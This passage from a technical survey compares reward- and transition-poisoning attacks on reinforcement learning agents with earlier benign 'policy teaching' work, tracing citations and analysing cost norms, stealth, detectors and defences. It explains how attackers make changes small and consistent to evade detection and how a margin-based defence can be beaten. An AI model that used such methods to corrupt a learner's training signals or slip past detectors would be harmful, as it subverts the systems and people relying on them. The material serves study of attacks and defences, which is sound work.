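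They define the margin on whole policies, requiring the target's average reward to exceed that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |A|^|S| − 1 other policies, but it is again enough to check the target's |S| · (|A| − 1) neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state.

The proof starts from a target that beats all its neighbours by ε, which makes it the unique best policy by the argument about single departures. Any policy that differs from the target in several states is therefore worse than the target. In at least one of those states, switching to the target's action must improve the policy. Repeating this until only one difference is left produces a neighbour, which is at least ε below the target. Each switch raised the average reward, so the original policy must also be at least ε below the target.

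The target's margin over a neighbour in average reward equals the Q-value margin at the state where they disagree, multiplied by the share of time the neighbour spends in that state. If the neighbour spends a tenth of its time there, a margin of 0.1 in average reward requires a Q-value margin of 1. The same ε can therefore be much stricter in Rakhsha and colleagues' formulation than in Ma and colleagues'.

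When the attacker changes only rewards, the share of time that a policy spends in each state stays fixed. The attacker can compute these shares beforehand, and each policy's average reward is a sum of rewards weighted by these shares. As before, the problem is a convex programme with linear constraints and has a solution for every target.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove this with an attack that lowers only the rewards of non-target actions. For a non-target action a in state s, the attacker starts with the amount by which the neighbour that takes a outperforms the target, adds ε, and divides by the share of time the neighbour spends in s. If the result is positive, the attacker lowers R(s, a) by that amount. The norm of these reductions is an upper bound on the norm of the smallest reward change that succeeds.

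The lower bound is half the largest reduction, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the possible next states of any two state-action pairs overlap. In Rakhsha and colleagues' main test environment, this number is 0.1 because every action has a 10% chance of leading to a random state. With the ℓ∞ norm, the upper bound is therefore 20 times the lower bound. As in Ma and colleagues' work, the target's initial disadvantage determines the order of magnitude, and the structure of the MDP determines how precise the estimate can be.

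### Attacks on transitions can fail

An attacker who changes only transitions has a harder problem. The share of time that a policy spends in each state depends on the attacker's choices, and the constraints multiply these unknown shares by unknown transition probabilities, so the problem is no longer convex. Rakhsha and colleagues also do not let the attacker reduce any probability below a set fraction of its original value, so that every state stays reachable.

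Sometimes no attack exists. A policy's average reward always lies between the lowest and highest rewards in the MDP, so if these differ by less than ε, no change to the transitions can create the margin.

Rakhsha and colleagues give a condition that guarantees that an attack exists. Their attack redirects non-target actions towards the state that is worst for an agent following the target policy, and leaves transitions after target actions unchanged. The worst state resembles the hole in the middle of Rabinovich and colleagues' grid. The attack works if this state is bad enough to outweigh the non-target action's immediate reward. The required difference grows with ε and with the time the target policy may need to get from one state to another.

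The two-state example has no such state, because A and B are equally good under the policy of always moving.

The main test environment is a chain of four states in which the agent can go left or right. The reward is 0.5 in the two middle states and −0.5 in the last, while the reward in the first varies between experiments. An action works as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a random state. The attacker wants the agent to go right everywhere. Attacks on rewards succeeded at every margin tested, up to 1, although larger margins required larger changes. Attacks on transitions were infeasible for margins above 0.85. Rakhsha and colleagues searched for these attacks with an approximate method, so the exact threshold may partly depend on that method.

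Attacks on transitions also took much longer to compute. For the four-state chain, solving the programme for rewards took about 0.01 seconds, while the search for transitions took 3.3 seconds. With 100 states, these times rose to 0.8 and 157 seconds.

The search is faster if the attacker may only change what happens after non-target actions, because the problem becomes convex and splits into a separate small problem for each non-target action in each state. With 100 states, this version took 1.2 seconds. But these restricted attacks could require much larger changes to the environment than attacks that also alter target actions. They are mainly useful against agents that learn while acting.

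### Changing rewards and transitions together

The longer version of the work, which Rakhsha and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021, lets the attacker change both at once and covers agents that discount their rewards. For each state-action pair, the cost is now

C_r · (change in reward) + C_p · (total change in transition probabilities)

and the attacker minimises a norm of these costs over all pairs. The weights C_r and C_p determine how expensive the two kinds of change are relative to each other. Making one of them extremely large brings back the attacks on rewards or transitions alone.

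To make a non-target action less attractive, the attacker can lower its reward or make it lead to a worse state. A unit of cost spent on the reward lowers the action's Q-value by 1/C_r. A unit spent on moving probability from a good state to the worst one lowers it by

γ · (value of the good state − value of the worst state) / (2 · C_p)

The factor of 2 appears because moving probability changes two entries, one down and one up. Changing transitions is therefore more efficient than changing rewards only when landing in the wrong state lowers the agent's value enough. In Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments, with C_r = 3, C_p = 1 and γ = 0.99, the two states have to differ in value by more than about 0.67.

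They use this comparison to construct an attack that changes transitions first, as long as this costs less than changing rewards, and then changes rewards to achieve the rest. The cost of this attack is an upper bound on the cost of the best one. The construction also shows that a joint attack always exists, since the attacker can change rewards when changing transitions is not enough.

In the four-state chain with discounted rewards, attacks on transitions alone failed for margins above 0.75. Joint attacks always succeeded, and could require much smaller changes to the environment than attacks on either rewards or transitions alone. But they again took more computation. With 100 states, a joint attack took 273 seconds to find, while an attack on rewards alone took 0.6 seconds.

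### The programmes side by side

Unlike a principal in policy teaching, an attacker can lower rewards. When rewards attach to actions, the principal's inability to lower them never makes a target policy unreachable by itself, because the principal can raise the rewards of all target actions until the policy is optimal. An attacker can achieve the same result by lowering the rewards of all other actions. The table shows the results for the two-state example when the Q-value of moving must exceed that of staying by 1.

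| Permitted changes | Reward for staying | Reward for moving | Value of always moving | ℓ2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increases only | 1 | 2 | 20 | 2.83 |
| Increases and decreases | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Decreases for non-target actions only | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |

The agent moves in all three cases, but the value it expects ranges from 0 to 20, compared with 10 for its best policy before the changes. The inducement constraint concerns only the difference between the two actions, so it doesn't determine how well off the agent will be. In policy teaching, the ban on punishments partly determines this, but the attack formulations have no equivalent rule.

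A target can be unreachable for the principal because of the spending limit or because incentives in the basic model depend only on the state. The next table compares that model with the two attacks on planning agents.

| | Policy teaching, 2008 | Policy poisoning, 2019 | Environment poisoning, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision variable | An incentive for each state | The reward in each record | The reward function or the transition probabilities |
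| Constraint | The target beats every single departure by ε in the expected value of the next state | The target beats every single departure by ε in Q-value | The target beats every neighbour by ε in average reward |
| Objective | Lowest expected spending | Smallest norm of the changes across records | Smallest norm of the changes across state-action pairs |
| Sign restriction | No punishments | None | None on rewards |
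| Other limits | A cap on expected spending | None | Transition probabilities must keep a set fraction of their original value |
| Rewards attach to | States, with an extension to actions | State-action pairs | State-action pairs |
| What the designer knows | The agent's MDP, including its rewards | The data and the learner's method | The original MDP, but not the agent's algorithm |
| Always solvable? | No | Yes, with finitely many states and actions | Yes for rewards, no for transitions |

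## What the citation record shows about descent

There is little evidence that security researchers created the attacks of 2019 and 2020 by taking policy teaching and putting an attacker in the principal's place, even though the constraint in Ma and colleagues' attack is almost the same as the one Zhang and Parkes published eleven years earlier. An attack from 2021 does build directly on a policy teaching paper, but on the one about changing transitions.

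### From machine teaching to policy poisoning

Xiaojin Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called machine teaching "an inverse problem to machine learning" in the title of a 2015 paper. The teacher starts with a desired model and looks for data that would produce it. The desired model is normally correct, but a teacher could also choose a wrong one. The same year, Shike Mei and Zhu published *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, in which the teacher is an attacker.

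In 2018, Zhu and Yuzhe Ma co-wrote two papers on attacks against multi-armed bandits. A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Websites use such learners to recommend news articles and rank advertisements.

Ma and Zhu then worked on the 2019 attack, which Ma and colleagues present as the next step: researchers had poisoned supervised learners and bandits, but not yet reinforcement learners. The step is also a natural one mathematically. In a bandit, every action leads back to the same state, so the target action's margin in Q-value is just its margin in reward:

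r(target) ≥ r(a) + ε for every other action a

With several states, the attacker also has to consider where each action leads, which is what the Q-values add.

Of the 22 works that Ma and colleagues cite, 13 concern attacks on machine learning and four concern reward shaping. Three are about teaching by demonstration, where the learner infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. One is on linear-quadratic control and one is on optimisation software. Ma and colleagues cite neither Zhang and Parkes's 2008 paper on value-based policy teaching nor the 2009 paper the two wrote with Yiling Chen on learning an agent's reward function.

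These two Harvard papers would have been a closer comparison than teaching by demonstration. Ma and colleagues say their attack differs from demonstration teaching mainly in its learner, which receives rewards, but the agents in the Harvard papers receive them too.

The attack research did borrow some material from research on teaching. Ma and colleagues took their two grid worlds from a 2012 paper by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes on teaching sequential decision tasks. But that paper belongs to the literature on demonstrations, which developed separately from work on incentives.

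Zhu also co-wrote Rakhsha and colleagues' 2020 paper, which cites both Harvard papers. The simplest explanation is that the group came across them between the two projects, though it may have known of them earlier and not cited them.

Xuezhou Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that adjust to the agent's learning in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Three of its four authors had worked on the 2019 attack, and the fourth, Adish Singla, also worked with Rakhsha. Later papers, such as *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), still cite the bandit attacks.

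Another group came to a similar attack from computer security. Huang and Quanyan Zhu's *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019) studies agents that receive falsified costs and treats the falsification as a form of cyber deception. Other work in that field covers honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders, and defences that keep changing a system so that an intruder's knowledge goes out of date. The paper came out a few months before the one by Ma and colleagues, who do not cite it. So even within security research, people reached the idea of corrupting an agent's rewards by more than one route.

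### How policy teaching became an attack in 2020

Rakhsha and colleagues use "policy teaching" in their title and cite both Harvard papers, so influence seems more likely here. But their introduction lists the two papers among "existing works on poisoning attacks", next to the attacks by Ma and colleagues and by Huang and Zhu, and describes them as work in which an adversary poisons the reward function and the agent then plans. The order of events is right, but in Zhang and Parkes's examples, teachers, parents and shops change the rewards through offers they make openly.

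An appendix to the paper has a paragraph on teaching reinforcement learners. It cites nine works on machine teaching and seven on teaching by demonstration, but not the Harvard papers. Rakhsha and colleagues explain there that their work differs from teaching by demonstration because their agents find policies based on rewards. This is equally true of Zhang and Parkes's agents.

Rakhsha and colleagues use the two Harvard papers mainly to show what is new in their own. They say earlier work changed only rewards, dealt with agents that discount future rewards, and attacked planners, which is true of both Harvard papers. They also say the poisoning literature standardly assumes that the attacker knows the original MDP, but Zhang and Parkes devoted much of their work to principals who do not know the agent's rewards.

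The mathematics in Rakhsha and colleagues' paper comes from other sources. They adapt Ma and colleagues' proof to average rewards to get a lower bound on the cost of reward attacks. To compare a policy with its neighbours, they use a 2005 result by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour on the difference between two policies' average rewards.

The 2020 title, which begins *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, resembles that of an even closer predecessor, Rabinovich and colleagues' 2010 paper *Cultivating Desired Behaviour: Policy Teaching Via Environment-Dynamics Tweaks*. Yet Rakhsha and colleagues do not cite the 2010 paper, and they describe changing transitions as part of the "key novelty" of their work.

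This novelty claim depends on what counts as an attack. If benign papers about changing rewards count as earlier attacks, then benign papers about changing transitions should too, and it is wrong to say that earlier work changed only rewards. If benign papers don't count, the claim stands, but the Harvard papers do not belong on the list. A footnote adds that designing environments to teach a target policy is "not well-understood in machine teaching". That may have been true of machine teaching, but Rabinovich and colleagues had studied the problem ten years earlier in a neighbouring field.

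The phrase "policy teaching" could have come from machine teaching. Zhu and Singla had published on machine teaching, including a joint overview in 2018. Rakhsha and colleagues write of "teaching/forcing" the agent to execute the target policy, and the code for their attacks is in a file called teacher.py.

Two of Rakhsha's co-authors, Singla and Goran Radanovic, later classified policy teaching differently in a paper with Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker who controls another agent that the victim interacts with. They treat policy teaching as a separate line of work and describe its formal settings as "quite similar" to those of targeted reward poisoning. This is more accurate than calling the earlier papers attacks, and they do not claim that the attacks came from those papers.

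### Rabinovich's method, first for teaching and then for attack

By 2021, Zinovi Rabinovich was at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where he supervised Hang Xu's doctoral work. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), including Rabinovich, published the first paper from that work, *Transferable Environment Poisoning*. They describe an attack on an agent's transitions during training and write that it was "inspired by Behaviour Cultivation", the method from 2010. In the thesis, *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu (2023) credits Rabinovich with the project's initial direction.

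Xu and colleagues also explain why a teaching method could serve as an attack. The learner in the 2010 paper pursues only its own reward and does not intend to follow the teacher's policy, while the teacher may want any behaviour. The method does not require them to have compatible interests.

Xu and colleagues keep the 2010 cost measure, based on the Kullback-Leibler rate, almost unchanged, and reuse the hilly grid on which Rabinovich and colleagues tested their teacher. The table shows what changed.

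| | Behaviour cultivation, 2010 | Environment poisoning, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the transitions | A teacher | An attacker |
| Target policy | An action for every state | Actions for selected states |
| Learner | Policy iteration with known transitions | Q-learning, Sarsa or Monte Carlo, which learn from experience |
| How the changes are chosen | By optimising over a model of the learner's algorithm | By a trained neural network that responds to the learner's current policy |
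| Test environments | Hilly grids | A hilly grid and a grid with two goals |

In the hilly grid, the attack got the victim to take the desired action in 95% of the target states. Xu and colleagues compared it with two versions of Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues' reward attack, which reached 85% and 40%. The grid with two goals is modelled on one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, so it goes back to Cakmak and Lopes's work on teaching. Here the attacker has to get the victim to the farther goal by changing the transitions, whereas Ma and colleagues changed the rewards.

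These papers continued to reclassify benign work. Xu and colleagues group the 2010 paper, whose main example is a parent fitting safety wheels to a child's bicycle, with Rakhsha and colleagues' attack as "environment poisoning". They also cite the two Harvard papers as examples of "reward manipulation". Xu repeats that sentence in his thesis but changes the phrase to "reward poisoning". The thesis no longer cites the 2010 paper as an example of environment poisoning, though it still acknowledges the debt to it.

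### Could both fields have found the constraint independently?

The shared inducement constraint could have arisen independently. Ma and colleagues use the Bellman optimality equation, the standard equation for optimal Q-values, to prove that each table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function when the transitions and discount factor are fixed. Anyone who wants to make a policy optimal can therefore choose Q-values that favour it and calculate the rewards from them, as in the proof that an attack always exists.

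In the two-state example, suppose moving should beat staying by 1. With Q-values of 10 for moving and 9 for staying, both states are worth 10, and the next state always contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9. The rewards are then 1 for moving and 0 for staying, which is Ma and colleagues' attack. With Q-values of 20 and 19, the next state contributes 18, and the rewards are 2 for moving and 1 for staying. This is the principal's solution, which adds reward for moving and leaves the reward for staying unchanged. Both solutions follow from the same equation, so neither group needed to see the other's work.

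Ma and colleagues work from the Bellman equation and do not cite Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, the source of Zhang and Parkes's inequalities. Anyone who wants a unique best policy and a well-defined minimum has to rule out ties, so the margin ε is not a sign of copying.

Features that the mathematics does not require are more informative about descent. Zhang and Parkes forbid punishments, limit the principal's expected spending, and infer the agent's rewards from its responses to trial incentives. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Rakhsha and colleagues use any of these features or discuss why an attacker could do without them. The distinctive parts of the 2019 attack are a training set, a learner that estimates rewards from it, and a norm that measures the changes, all of which fit the data-poisoning literature that Ma and colleagues cite.

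### How strong each link is

A shared name is weak evidence of descent, especially when it contains a word as common as "teaching". A shared formula is also weak evidence if people working on the same problem would arrive at it independently. Shared authors show that someone knew the earlier work, but not that they used it. The strongest evidence is a later paper that credits the earlier work and contains recognisable parts of it.

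| Earlier work | Later work | Shared name | Shared formula | Shared authors | Direct borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard papers | Ma and colleagues | No | Inducement constraint | No | None, and no citation |
| Harvard papers | Rakhsha and colleagues | "Policy teaching" | Inducement constraint, for average rewards | No | None stated; cited as attacks |
| Teaching literature | Ma and colleagues | "Teaching", for related work | Same general problem | Xiaojin Zhu | Two grid worlds |
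| Rabinovich and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | "Behaviour cultivation", as the inspiration | Kullback-Leibler rate | Zinovi Rabinovich | Core idea, cost measure and hilly grid |

Author lists do not show contacts such as a shared department or a conversation at a conference, so groups with a "no" in that column may still have met.

The best-documented path from Zhang and Parkes to an attack runs through the 2010 paper by Rabinovich and colleagues. Lachlan Dufton and Kate Larson extended the Harvard linear programme to many agents in 2009, then worked with Rabinovich on changing transitions. Rabinovich and colleagues cite both Harvard papers and accept that their method could count as a form of environment design, but they call it "a separate line of study". They see a closer resemblance to Banerjee and Peng's 2005 work on repeated games, in which one player plans how to steer an opponent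 towards a strategy that suits the planner. The method no longer used the linear programme by the time it became an attack. Xu and colleagues inherited from Harvard, indirectly, only the problem of changing an agent's environment so that it chooses a policy someone else wants.

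## Cost and stealth: from money spent to size of change

A principal and an attacker can make exactly the same change to an agent's rewards and count its cost differently. A principal who adds Δ(s, a) to the reward for action a in state s pays only when the agent takes that action. If d(s) is the discounted number of visits to s under the target policy π, the principal expects to spend

Σ d(s) · Δ(s, π(s))

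The attacker's norm measures the size of the changes across all actions in all states, including actions that the agent never takes. It ignores signs, so lowering a reward by 2 counts the same as raising it by 2. The principal, by contrast, would take in money by lowering the reward for a target action.

The table gives both measures for three ways to make the agent in the two-state example always move, with a Q-value margin of 1.

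| Solution | Change to each reward for staying | Change to each reward for moving | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Principal's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only | 0 | +2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 20 |
| Split attack | −1 | +1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Lower non-target rewards only | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 0 |

An attacker who uses the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm prefers the split attack. A principal would prefer to lower the rewards for staying, which costs nothing, but the ban on punishments leaves only the most expensive of the three solutions.

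### What each norm favours

The three solutions tie under ℓ1 because the example requires a fixed total amount of change. Moving beats staying by at least 1 in A if 0.1 · V(A) ≥ R(A, stay) + 1, and the same holds for B. V(A) + V(B) is ten times the sum of the two rewards for moving, so adding the two conditions gives

R(A, move) + R(B, move) − R(A, stay) − R(B, stay) ≥ 2

The left-hand side starts at −2, so the changes must add up to at least 4. The attacker can reach this total with two changes, by raising the reward for leaving B by 3.8 and lowering the reward for staying in A by 0.2. The attacker can also change only the reward for leaving B, raising it by about 4.22. The ℓ1 norm of this single change is only slightly larger than that of the split attack, but its ℓ2 norm is more than twice as large and its ℓ∞ norm more than four times as large.

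Under ℓ1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm wherever the attacker makes it, so the attacker concentrates on the rewards that affect the policy most, which usually means changing only a few. Under ℓ2, doubling a change quadruples its contribution to the sum of squares, which favours spreading the changes out. Under ℓ∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker can change every other reward by the same amount without increasing the norm.

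Ma and colleagues repeated their experiments with the ℓ1 norm, and the attacks became much sparser. In the first grid world, the attacker changed only one reward, adding 3.27 to the reward for an action at the goal that the agent can repeat forever. The attacker changed 12 of 124 rewards in the second grid world and 10 of 400 for the simulated vehicle. The vehicle changes averaged about 0.54, roughly 15 times the typical change in the ℓ2 attack, which altered rewards throughout the data.

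### What the ban on punishments was doing

If a principal can fine the agent 2 for staying, the agent always moves and never pays the fine, so the principal spends nothing. The same method works for any target policy when rewards attach to actions. The principal sets a large enough fine for every non-target action, and an agent that plans correctly avoids those actions.

The principal can even make a profit. Suppose it also charges the agent 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. This lowers the value of every policy by 10 and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the agent still always moves. The principal's spending is now −10. A charge of 100 per step would bring in 1,000. The charge can keep growing because the agent in the model cannot leave and spending has an upper limit but no lower one.

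Without the ban on punishments, Zhang and Parkes's linear programme would have no minimum, because adding the same negative incentive to every state always reduces spending further without affecting the inducement constraint. As well as protecting the agent, the ban makes it meaningful to speak of the cheapest incentives.

An attacker who minimises a norm doesn't need the ban to keep the problem well defined. A uniform charge would move the rewards further from their original values, which increases the norm without helping the attacker.

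A ban on lowering rewards would also restrict some attackers. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) cites a 2020 proof by Feng, Parkes and Xu that common bandit algorithms are robust if the attacker cannot lower rewards. Parkes also worked on policy teaching. An attacker who can only raise rewards has to keep raising the target action's reward for as long as the learner takes it, while one who lowers the other actions' rewards intervenes less often as the learner comes to avoid them.

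### Promises that cost nothing

Promised rewards, like fines, can work without money changing hands. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), a version of work first presented in 2003, shows that an outsider can sometimes influence a game by promising payments it never has to make.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of what it would get there alone. The outsider wants them to choose different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and the slow one is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 therefore chooses the fast provider, agent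 2 chooses the slow one, and the outsider pays nothing.

The "k" in the title is the most the outsider may have to pay. For a single desired outcome, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest k is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from that outcome alone. It is zero exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating alone. If the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, finding the lowest k is NP-hard, as is policy teaching when the principal has not settled on a target policy.

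With only one agent, the formula gives the same minimum payment as in policy teaching, which is 10 in the two-state example. Free promises cannot replace fines here, because a lone agent meets the promise's conditions by following the target policy, and the principal has to pay. In the two-provider game, each agent's promised payment depends on what the other agent does.

Monderer and Tennenholtz also rule out negative payments, so their outsider cannot force the players to pay anything. It cannot change the rules of the game either, and can influence the players only because they trust it to keep its promises. A shop offering discounts is in a similar position. An attacker with write access to a data set, however, does not need the agent's trust or consent.

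### Is a small change a hidden change?

Rakhsha and colleagues say that their attacker wants a "stealthy attack with minimal cost to avoid being detected". But neither their model nor the one in Ma and colleagues' paper includes anyone who looks for an attack, and stealth means only that the attacker's change has a small norm.

The choice of norm shows a difficulty with this definition. Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse attacks, which ℓ1 favours, can be "harder to detect", but don't test this. Rakhsha and colleagues consider ℓ∞ most suitable for attacks on planners, and ℓ1 for attacks on online learners, where costs accumulate over time. An ℓ∞ attack may change every reward a little, while an ℓ1 attack may change one reward a lot, and different people could find each hard to notice.

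In the two-state example, the split attack has the smallest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the three attacks, but it can be the hardest or the easiest to detect, depending on the check. If someone checks whether all four recorded rewards lie between 0 and 1, as genuine rewards do, the split attack passes because it only swaps the two values. The other two attacks fail because one produces a reward of 2 and the other a reward of −1. If the checker instead picks one record at random and measures its reward again, this always exposes the split attack, which changed all four records, but exposes each of the others only half the time.

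If a data set has 100 copies of a record, an attacker who wants to raise their average reward by 1 can add 1 to each copy's reward or 100 to a single copy's. The ℓ1 norm of the change is 100 either way. But a single reward that is 100 higher than the rest stands out, while adding 1 to every reward leaves the differences between the copies unchanged.

Wang and colleagues add a detector to the bandit model, a decision problem with only one state. They point out that earlier studies of reward poisoning in reinforcement learning, including Ma and colleagues', ignore the possibility of detection. Wang and colleagues' detector uses a homogeneity test, which checks whether all the rewards for an action could have come from the same distribution. The learner keeps a running average for each action, with an error band that narrows as more rewards arrive. It raises an alarm if the bands calculated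 at different times for the same action have no point in common. The learner can set the probability of a false alarm in advance, and Wang and colleagues set it to at most 5% in their experiments.

Earlier bandit attacks, including one from a 2018 paper that Yuzhe Ma and Xiaojin Zhu co-wrote, lower the rewards of non-target actions by amounts that vary over time. In simulations with 10 and 30 actions, the detector usually caught the 2018 attack. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack to evade it. For most non-target actions, the attacker chooses a reduction the first time the learner tries the action and uses the same reduction every time after that. The rewards are wrong but consistent, so the detector finds no inconsistency, even if the reduction is large.

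The first action that the learner tries is an exception. The attacker leaves that action's first reward unchanged and later lowers its average reward only as far as the detector's error bands allow. This works against two standard learning algorithms if the first reward is not too far above the target action's true average. Wang and colleagues prove that any undetected attack will probably fail if the gap is larger than the error band permits. They also construct other learning algorithms against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds.

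This result is more informative than a small norm. Ma et al. and Rakhsha et al. prove that an attack on rewards exists for every target policy, but some targets may be impossible to achieve once the learner can raise an alarm.

### A defence that assumes a minimal attack

Keeping an attack small can also give the agent information about it. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, two of whom had worked on the 2020 attack, use this information to limit the damage.

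The agent sees only the poisoned rewards. It assumes that the attacker made the smallest change to the original rewards, in ℓ2 norm, that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by a margin ε. The target policy is the best one under the poisoned rewards, so the agent can identify it. The agent then works out which original rewards such an attack could have turned into the ones it sees.

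If the target policy beats a neighbouring policy by more than ε, a minimal attacker had no reason to make that neighbour any worse. The attack must have worked against the neighbours that trail by exactly ε. For each of these, the agent can calculate the direction in which the attacker would have changed the rewards, but not the size of the change. This leaves a set of possible original rewards, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over that set.

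In the two-state example, the split attack leaves the agent with rewards of 0 for staying and 1 for moving. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in A or B and knows the margin. If the attacker treated both states alike, the original rewards were x for staying and 1 − x for moving, for some x ≥ 0. The true value of x is 1, but the agent cannot rule out any other, including 0, which would mean there was no attack.

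- Always moving is worth 10 · (1 − x), which can be arbitrarily bad.
- Always staying is worth 10x, which may be 0.
- Choosing each action half the time is worth 5, whatever x is.

The defence therefore picks the even mix, which is also worth 5 if the attacker treated the two states differently. The agent earns half of the 10 it could have earned without the attack, but it would have earned nothing by following the attacker's policy.

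In general, the agent can find the defence policy with a linear programme. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy's true return is at least as high as its return under the poisoned rewards. The agent can calculate the poisoned return, so it has a lower bound on the true return. In the example, both returns are 5.

They tested the defence on a four-state chain like the one in Rakhsha and colleagues' work, scoring policies by their discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. Under the true rewards, the best policy scored 0.34, the defence policy 0.03, and the attacker's target policy −0.42. (The paper's caption seems to swap the target's true and poisoned scores.) The defence also did much better than the target policy in a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid world, as long as the agent did not underestimate the attacker's margin.

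The guarantee depends on the attack being minimal. Suppose an attacker in the two-state example uses the payment-only solution, so the agent sees 1 for staying and 2 for moving. The defence again picks the even mix, which is still a sensible hedge in this case. But the guaranteed minimum is now 15, three times the policy's true value, which is still 5.

The agent also needs an upper bound on ε. If the bound is too low, the agent finds no neighbour close enough to the target to suggest an attack, so it accepts the poisoned rewards as genuine and follows the target policy. An attacker who knows the bound can therefore defeat the defence by choosing a slightly larger margin. In the two-state example, a Q-value margin of ε requires a reward change of 1 + ε in ℓ2 norm, so if the agent allows for margins up to 1, a change just above 2 is enough. A higher bound forces the attacker to make larger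 changes, but it also makes the agent more likely to treat genuine rewards as poisoned. If moving really earns 1 and staying earns 0, an agent that hedges earns 5 when it could have earned 10.

Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defence, because neighbours that trailed by exactly ε no longer do. Banihashem and colleagues made the agent more tolerant of small differences, which helped with noise but could lower its performance without noise. They also prove that, for some poisoned rewards, the original rewards could be such that the defence, which plans for the worst case, does arbitrarily worse than the target policy.

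### Models that include a detector

Some work from 2025 and 2026 models detection explicitly, although much of it is outside reinforcement learning. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that there is no generally agreed definition of detection risk. Its attacker weighs this risk against the damage done to a regression model. Other work still describes the attacker by a budget. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) limits the share of time steps that the attacker can corrupt and penalises large changes.

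Results differ on how easy poisoning is to detect. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) offers a proof that effectively poisoning a data set makes the attack detectable by a new statistical test. But in *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which covers attacks on the human preference data used to train image generators, detectors that looked for unusual rewards found at most 8.6% of the poisoned examples. This was little better than chance, since the detectors were set to flag 5% of clean examples by mistake. The two results are compatible because the proof relies on a particular definition of poisoning and a particular test, which a defender may not be using. In reinforcement learning, Hu, Sun and Zheng evaded several standard checks before, during and after training by altering the recorded next states (*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*,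 2026).

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an exact condition for when its detector works. The attacker sits between an agent and a physical system such as a power plant. It first watches the system to learn its transition probabilities, then sends the agent false states that fit what it has learned, while steering the real system towards disaster.

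By then, the agent has already learned Q-values from genuine feedback. At each step it calculates

Q(s, a) − r − γ · V(s′)

where r is the reward and s′ the next state it is shown. If the feedback is genuine and the Q-values are accurate, this difference should average out to about zero for each state-action pair. The agent raises an alarm if any of the averages is larger than its own errors could explain.

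Let e be an upper bound on the error in the agent's Q-values. Let Φ be the smallest shift, over all state-action pairs, that the attacker's mistaken transition probabilities cause in the expected reward plus discounted future value. Given enough data, Rani and Franceschetti's method is guaranteed to detect the attack without false alarms, with high probability, exactly when

Φ > 2 · (1 + γ) · e

With γ = 0.9, the shift must exceed 3.8 times the agent's error bound. Detection therefore depends on whether the agent knows its environment better than the attacker does. An attacker with a perfect model causes no shift, however much harm it does to the real system.

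The shift can also be zero in the two-state example, because both states are worth 10 to an agent that stays and the reward does not depend on the next state. An attacker could report A as B, or B as A, without changing any of the averages.

The method also requires a period of genuine feedback before the attack. If the rewards were poisoned from the start of training, the agent would learn Q-values that match the poisoned rewards, and the averages would stay close to zero as long as the attacker kept the changes consistent.

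## Online learners and incomplete knowledge

Zhang and Parkes assumed an agent that plans. They left online learners, which find a policy by trial and error, to future work. An attacker who sits between such a learner and the environment can change each reward or next state as it arrives, instead of rewriting a whole reward table in advance. But the attacker may have to repeat the same change for as long as the learner keeps acting.

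### Regret and average mismatch

Unlike a planner, which either adopts the target policy or doesn't, an online learner may never settle on a single policy, because it keeps trying other actions in case they are better. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore judge an attack by its average mismatch, the share of steps at which the learner's action differs from the target policy's. The attacker wants this share to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

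They judge the learner by its regret, which is the reward it has missed by not following the best policy from the start:

regret = T · ρ* − (total reward over T steps)

Here ρ* is the average reward per step of the best policy. A learner with a regret of 100 after 10,000 steps has earned an average of 0.01 less per step than it could have. Every learner loses some reward while it learns which actions are good, but the regret of a good algorithm grows more slowly than T. If this learner's regret grows in proportion to √T, it reaches 1,000 after a million steps, and the average loss per step falls to 0.001. Researchers call such algorithms "no-regret", although their total regret usually keeps growing.

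### How low regret helps the attacker

The attacker can use this guarantee without knowing which algorithm the learner runs. Rakhsha and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. The attacker constructs an environment in which the target policy beats every other policy by a margin ε in average reward, as in an attack on a planner.
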